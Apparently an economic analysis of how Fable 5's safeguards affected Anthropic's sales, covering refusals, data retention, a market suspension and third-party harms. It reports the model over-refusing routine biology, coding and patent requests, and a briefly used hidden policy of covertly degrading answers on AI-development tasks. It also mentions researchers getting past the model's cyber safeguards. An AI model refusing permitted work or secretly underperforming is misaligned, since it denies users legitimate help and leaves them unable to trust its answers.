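OpenRouter or a large cloud marketplace could probably produce the figures, if its privacy terms let it sort requests by subject. Anthropic can't see its rivals' sales, but it could compare its biology volume with the rest of its volume. That would be a weaker test, because a general boom in biology work would look like a response to the new classifier.

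### Fable 5's slow start

Many users complained about false positives in the first weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable returned in July, users said it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would fall back to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at recognizing legitimate requests. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe reported that Fable refused ordinary patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and thought its safeguards had become more sensitive after its return.

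These accounts are good evidence that the safeguards interrupted honest work, but weak evidence of lost sales, because people who complain about a product are often still using it and customers who leave may never post anything.

Spending data show that businesses were slow to adopt Fable, but not why. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in Fable's first month back, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed Fable's price, which was about twice Sol's.

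Complaints about price started before Fable launched. A week before the launch, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". In August, businesses told Ramp that they were setting cheaper models as company-wide defaults.

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, found analysts and Anthropic's own investors giving similar reasons: Fable was expensive, and older models could do most of what businesses needed. Kharazian told Hammond that data retention had also hampered adoption. (The article attributes the retention rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic describes them as its own policy.)

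By late August, businesses in Ramp's data were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable. A customer could have switched from Fable to Opus 5 for the lower price, the lighter safeguards, the lack of data retention or the quality of the work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on one coding test at $8.23 per task, while Fable scored 70.5% at $17.32. Given that price difference, even a customer who had never had a request blocked would have had good reason to switch.

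Fable also did better among some buyers than others. In July, it accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the developer gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, while Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1%. Fable therefore made up about 20% of spending on Anthropic's models there, compared with 11.4% in Ramp's data. Both groups faced the same list price, so the difference must come from the customers, including how much they valued the best model and how many objected to its rules. Neither source measures these reasons separately.

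### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable's short-lived hidden restrictions on AI development gave customers a reason for distrust. Anthropic wrote in the model's documentation (quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*) that it might alter a user's prompt or adjust the model's internal activity to make the model less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models.

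Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, explained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) why this bothered people who weren't building a rival to Claude. His app uses a recommendation system he trained himself. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

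Suppose Fable gives bad answers to 5% of ordinary requests and to every restricted request. Anthropic estimates that the hidden limits affect 0.03% of traffic, so they would cause about 0.6% of the average customer's bad answers. For an organization with 30% of its requests restricted, they would cause about 90%. Someone like Ready doesn't know which group he belongs to, so he has reason to distrust even answers that the limits didn't affect.

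The exposed-task design fails when a safeguard is hidden, because customers' distrust can spread to unexposed tasks and reduce market share for both exposed and unexposed tasks. The visible fallback that replaced the hidden safeguard at least lets customers see which requests it affected.

The original policy didn't last long enough to measure whether buyers left because of it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reversed the policy by June 10, the day after the launch. Fable disappeared from the market two days later. The quick reversal suggests that Anthropic took the reaction seriously, but critics' anger could have worried the company even if few customers were about to leave.

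### The 30-day retention rule

The best evidence that Anthropic lost customers because of a safeguard concerns data retention. Many businesses buy AI under zero data retention agreements, which require the provider to delete prompts and answers right away. From June 9, Anthropic kept all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) explained to corporate buyers that the policy overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out.

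*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because that would have exposed the puzzles. Anthropic had already written in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

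OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the underlying prompts or answers (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). A day later, news leaked that Anthropic would soften its requirement.

Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the 30 days of data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems scan the data and send warnings to the customer's own staff. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked with more than 100 customers on the design, and that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. Until the system was ready, eligible customers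 could use Fable with zero retention. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, business customers could keep the data on their own servers.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, and API prices stayed the same. Customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage. Storing the text costs almost nothing, but setting up the system and having staff review its warnings could cost much more. Those costs are part of the safety tax even though token prices don't include them.

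A company is unlikely to redesign a safeguard with 100 customers unless it expects to lose meaningful sales otherwise, but the redesign doesn't show how many sales it had already lost. Some customers who avoided Fable stayed on Opus, so Anthropic lost only the difference in revenue between the two models, not the whole account.

Public endorsements can't settle the question either, because a company can approve of a safeguard and still prefer a version that is less trouble. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces Anthropic's help page on the rule, which quoted the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe in support. Stripe later welcomed the alternative because it could keep its conversation logs in its own cloud account.

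Anthropic could estimate the loss by comparing customers affected by the retention rule with those who weren't. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied to organizations with zero-retention arrangements and made no difference to consumer plans, which already kept data. Suppose Fable was 3% of Claude spending at those organizations and 12% at other businesses. If the shares rose to 9% and 13% after Anthropic restored zero retention, the rule had been lowering Fable's share in the first group by about five percentage points, which is the six-point rise there minus the one-point rise at other businesses.

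But the first customers to ask for an exemption probably wanted Fable the most, so looking only at them would exaggerate the effect.

Anthropic also discusses the problems with Fable's data retention in its S-1, according to Mowshowitz, who lists them among the possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with customers' dislike of recent Opus models, competition from OpenAI's Astra and a seasonal lull. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in an S-1 shows that a loss is possible but not that it is large.

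### Where users went when Fable disappeared

The suspension from June 12 to July 1 looks like a natural experiment, because a popular model became unavailable overnight for reasons unrelated to its price. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each company's share of prompt tokens on OpenRouter before and during the suspension.

| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
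| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

The article concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the suspension, and any strong, cheap model would have gained users that week. The article's daily figures support attributing GLM's gain to the new model. From June 13 to 15, when Fable was gone and GLM-5.2 was not yet out, the older GLM-5.1 processed 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, less than its usual 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday was also below normal. GLM's traffic jumped only on the day of the announcement.

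(The zeros in the table can't be right, since 63 billion tokens a day would be nearly 2% of the total in the first week.)

The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on the baseline. Its share fell by 3.1 points from the week of Fable's launch, but by only 1.5 points from the week before. Anthropic still processed roughly a fifth more tokens in the last week of June than in the first, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion. Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter also predates Fable. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they had led for 30 straight weeks as of November 22, so the streak began around the start of May.

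Business adoption shows even less damage. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose 2.5 points to 41.0% in May, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports a further rise of 1.4 points to 42.4% in June. The share reached 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, while OpenAI's stayed between 39.5% and 39.8% throughout. Anthropic's growth slowed in June, but it slowed further after Fable came back.

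This measure counts any business that pays Anthropic anything, so it misses customers who stay but spend less. Of the businesses that used platforms offering open-weight models in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic. These businesses seem to have added suppliers more often than they replaced one. Okta, which manages companies' logins, found that the share of companies using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. The suspension may have encouraged some companies to find a backup provider, but the shift had already begun.

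Token share and revenue can also move in opposite directions. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models processed 29% of tokens in June but accounted for under 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). In July, Anthropic's share of tokens fell by two points to 29.8%, but its average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of other companies. Those figures imply its share of spending rose from about 61% to 65%, partly because Fable was back.

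The suspension could show which products Fable's customers choose when they can't use it, but even perfect data wouldn't measure dislike of safeguards. Everyone lost Fable, including customers who had never had a request blocked and customers who liked its protections. Economists summarize such second choices as diversion ratios, the share of a missing product's customers who move to each alternative. Safeguards drive away a much narrower group, whose second choices may be different. For example, an accountant who loses Fable can go back to Opus, while a security researcher tired of blocked requests may want a model with no classifiers.

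Three days was also too short for most businesses to build anything on Fable. Businesses that left later may have feared another suspension more than another false positive.

The suspension could support the opposite conclusion about safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it began after Amazon researchers got past Fable's protections and obtained information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same weaknesses. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added new cybersecurity safeguards. If the government would otherwise have kept Fable off the market, the July classifier should be compared with having no Fable sales at all. By that comparison, the classifier gained Anthropic far more revenue than its false positives could have lost.

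### Safety as a selling point

Some safeguards benefit the customer who pays for them. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has detected involved credentials stolen from business customers, a kind of theft that is hard to notice without monitoring. A bank might pay for a service that warns it when a thief is using its account. Classifiers and monitoring may also reassure a company that its own employees or AI agents won't cause a scandal.

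Anthropic chose the customers quoted in its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and they mostly praise control over their own data. One says the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. That is a gain over Anthropic's June rule, but it may not be a gain over a service that never retained data.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, makes a broader case that safety helps Anthropic. He thinks the company's sincere belief in its mission attracts researchers, many of them from OpenAI, and keeps its staff, mission and business aligned. He also notes that its safety policies tend to suit its commercial interests. For example, data retained under those policies could be valuable for training, although Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

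If Thompson is right, safety wins customers indirectly, by attracting better researchers who build better models. The exposed-task design would miss this benefit, because a better model gains share in every kind of work. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in business adoption fits his account, but Anthropic may instead have succeeded for other reasons, and that success may have allowed it to keep strict safeguards.

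Thompson suggested a test. He suspected that if Anthropic didn't lose many customers over the retention rule, it would eventually start using the data. Instead, Anthropic stopped holding the data of customers who objected, which is some evidence that buyers had more power over the policy than he expected.

Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its S-1 that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against developing AI responsibly. This commitment would mean little if safety never reduced profit. The commitment is consistent with safety attracting some customers and driving away others.

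A choice experiment could measure how much customers would pay for safeguards. Researchers would show buyers pairs of services that differ in price, speed, false positives, data retention and protection against stolen credentials, and ask which they would choose. If buyers split evenly between an unmonitored service at $10 per million tokens and an otherwise identical monitored one at $10.40, the typical buyer values the monitoring at about 40 cents per million tokens. Published experiments of this kind on commercial models' safeguards are hard to find, so any estimate of the premium for safety is still a guess.

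Such a survey would have to offer specific protections, because nearly everyone will say they want a "safer" model. It should include the people who approve the purchase as well as the developers who use the model, since a security chief may be willing to pay for monitoring that the developers don't want. People also tend to overstate what they would pay in a hypothetical purchase, so a trial with real contracts would be more convincing.

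### Harm to people who aren't customers

A biology or cybersecurity classifier mainly protects people outside the sale. It works by stopping others from misusing the model, so an honest customer gets the same protection whether it buys from the company that uses the classifier or from a rival. The customer therefore has little reason to pay extra for the classifier, and good reason to leave if it blocks legitimate work.

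Suppose a provider's safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is $10 million a year, or 10 cents per million tokens if the provider sells 100 trillion tokens a year. Suppose also that the safeguards cost 5 cents per million tokens and that customers would pay 1 cent for the protection they get themselves. The safeguards then cost 4 cents more per million tokens than customers would pay for them, even though their total value to everyone, including customers, is 11 cents.

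Liability law could make the provider take the other 10 cents into account, but only up to what it can pay, so a provider that can't pay for the worst outcomes has too little financial reason to prevent them. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

A provider can also lose market share because a safeguard worked. If a criminal group cancels its account because a classifier keeps blocking its attacks, the provider loses tokens and revenue just as it does when a vaccine laboratory leaves. An exposed-task comparison would combine the two losses unless the analyst could separate harmful requests from legitimate ones.

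The benefit to third parties shrinks if attackers can use another model. If nine in ten of the attacks that the classifier stops would go ahead with an unguarded open-weight model, the 10-cent benefit in the example falls to 1 cent. The safeguards are then worth 2 cents in total, less than they cost. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it claims that other public models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon case. Sales figures don't show what attackers can do with the alternatives, so testing the argument requires other evidence.
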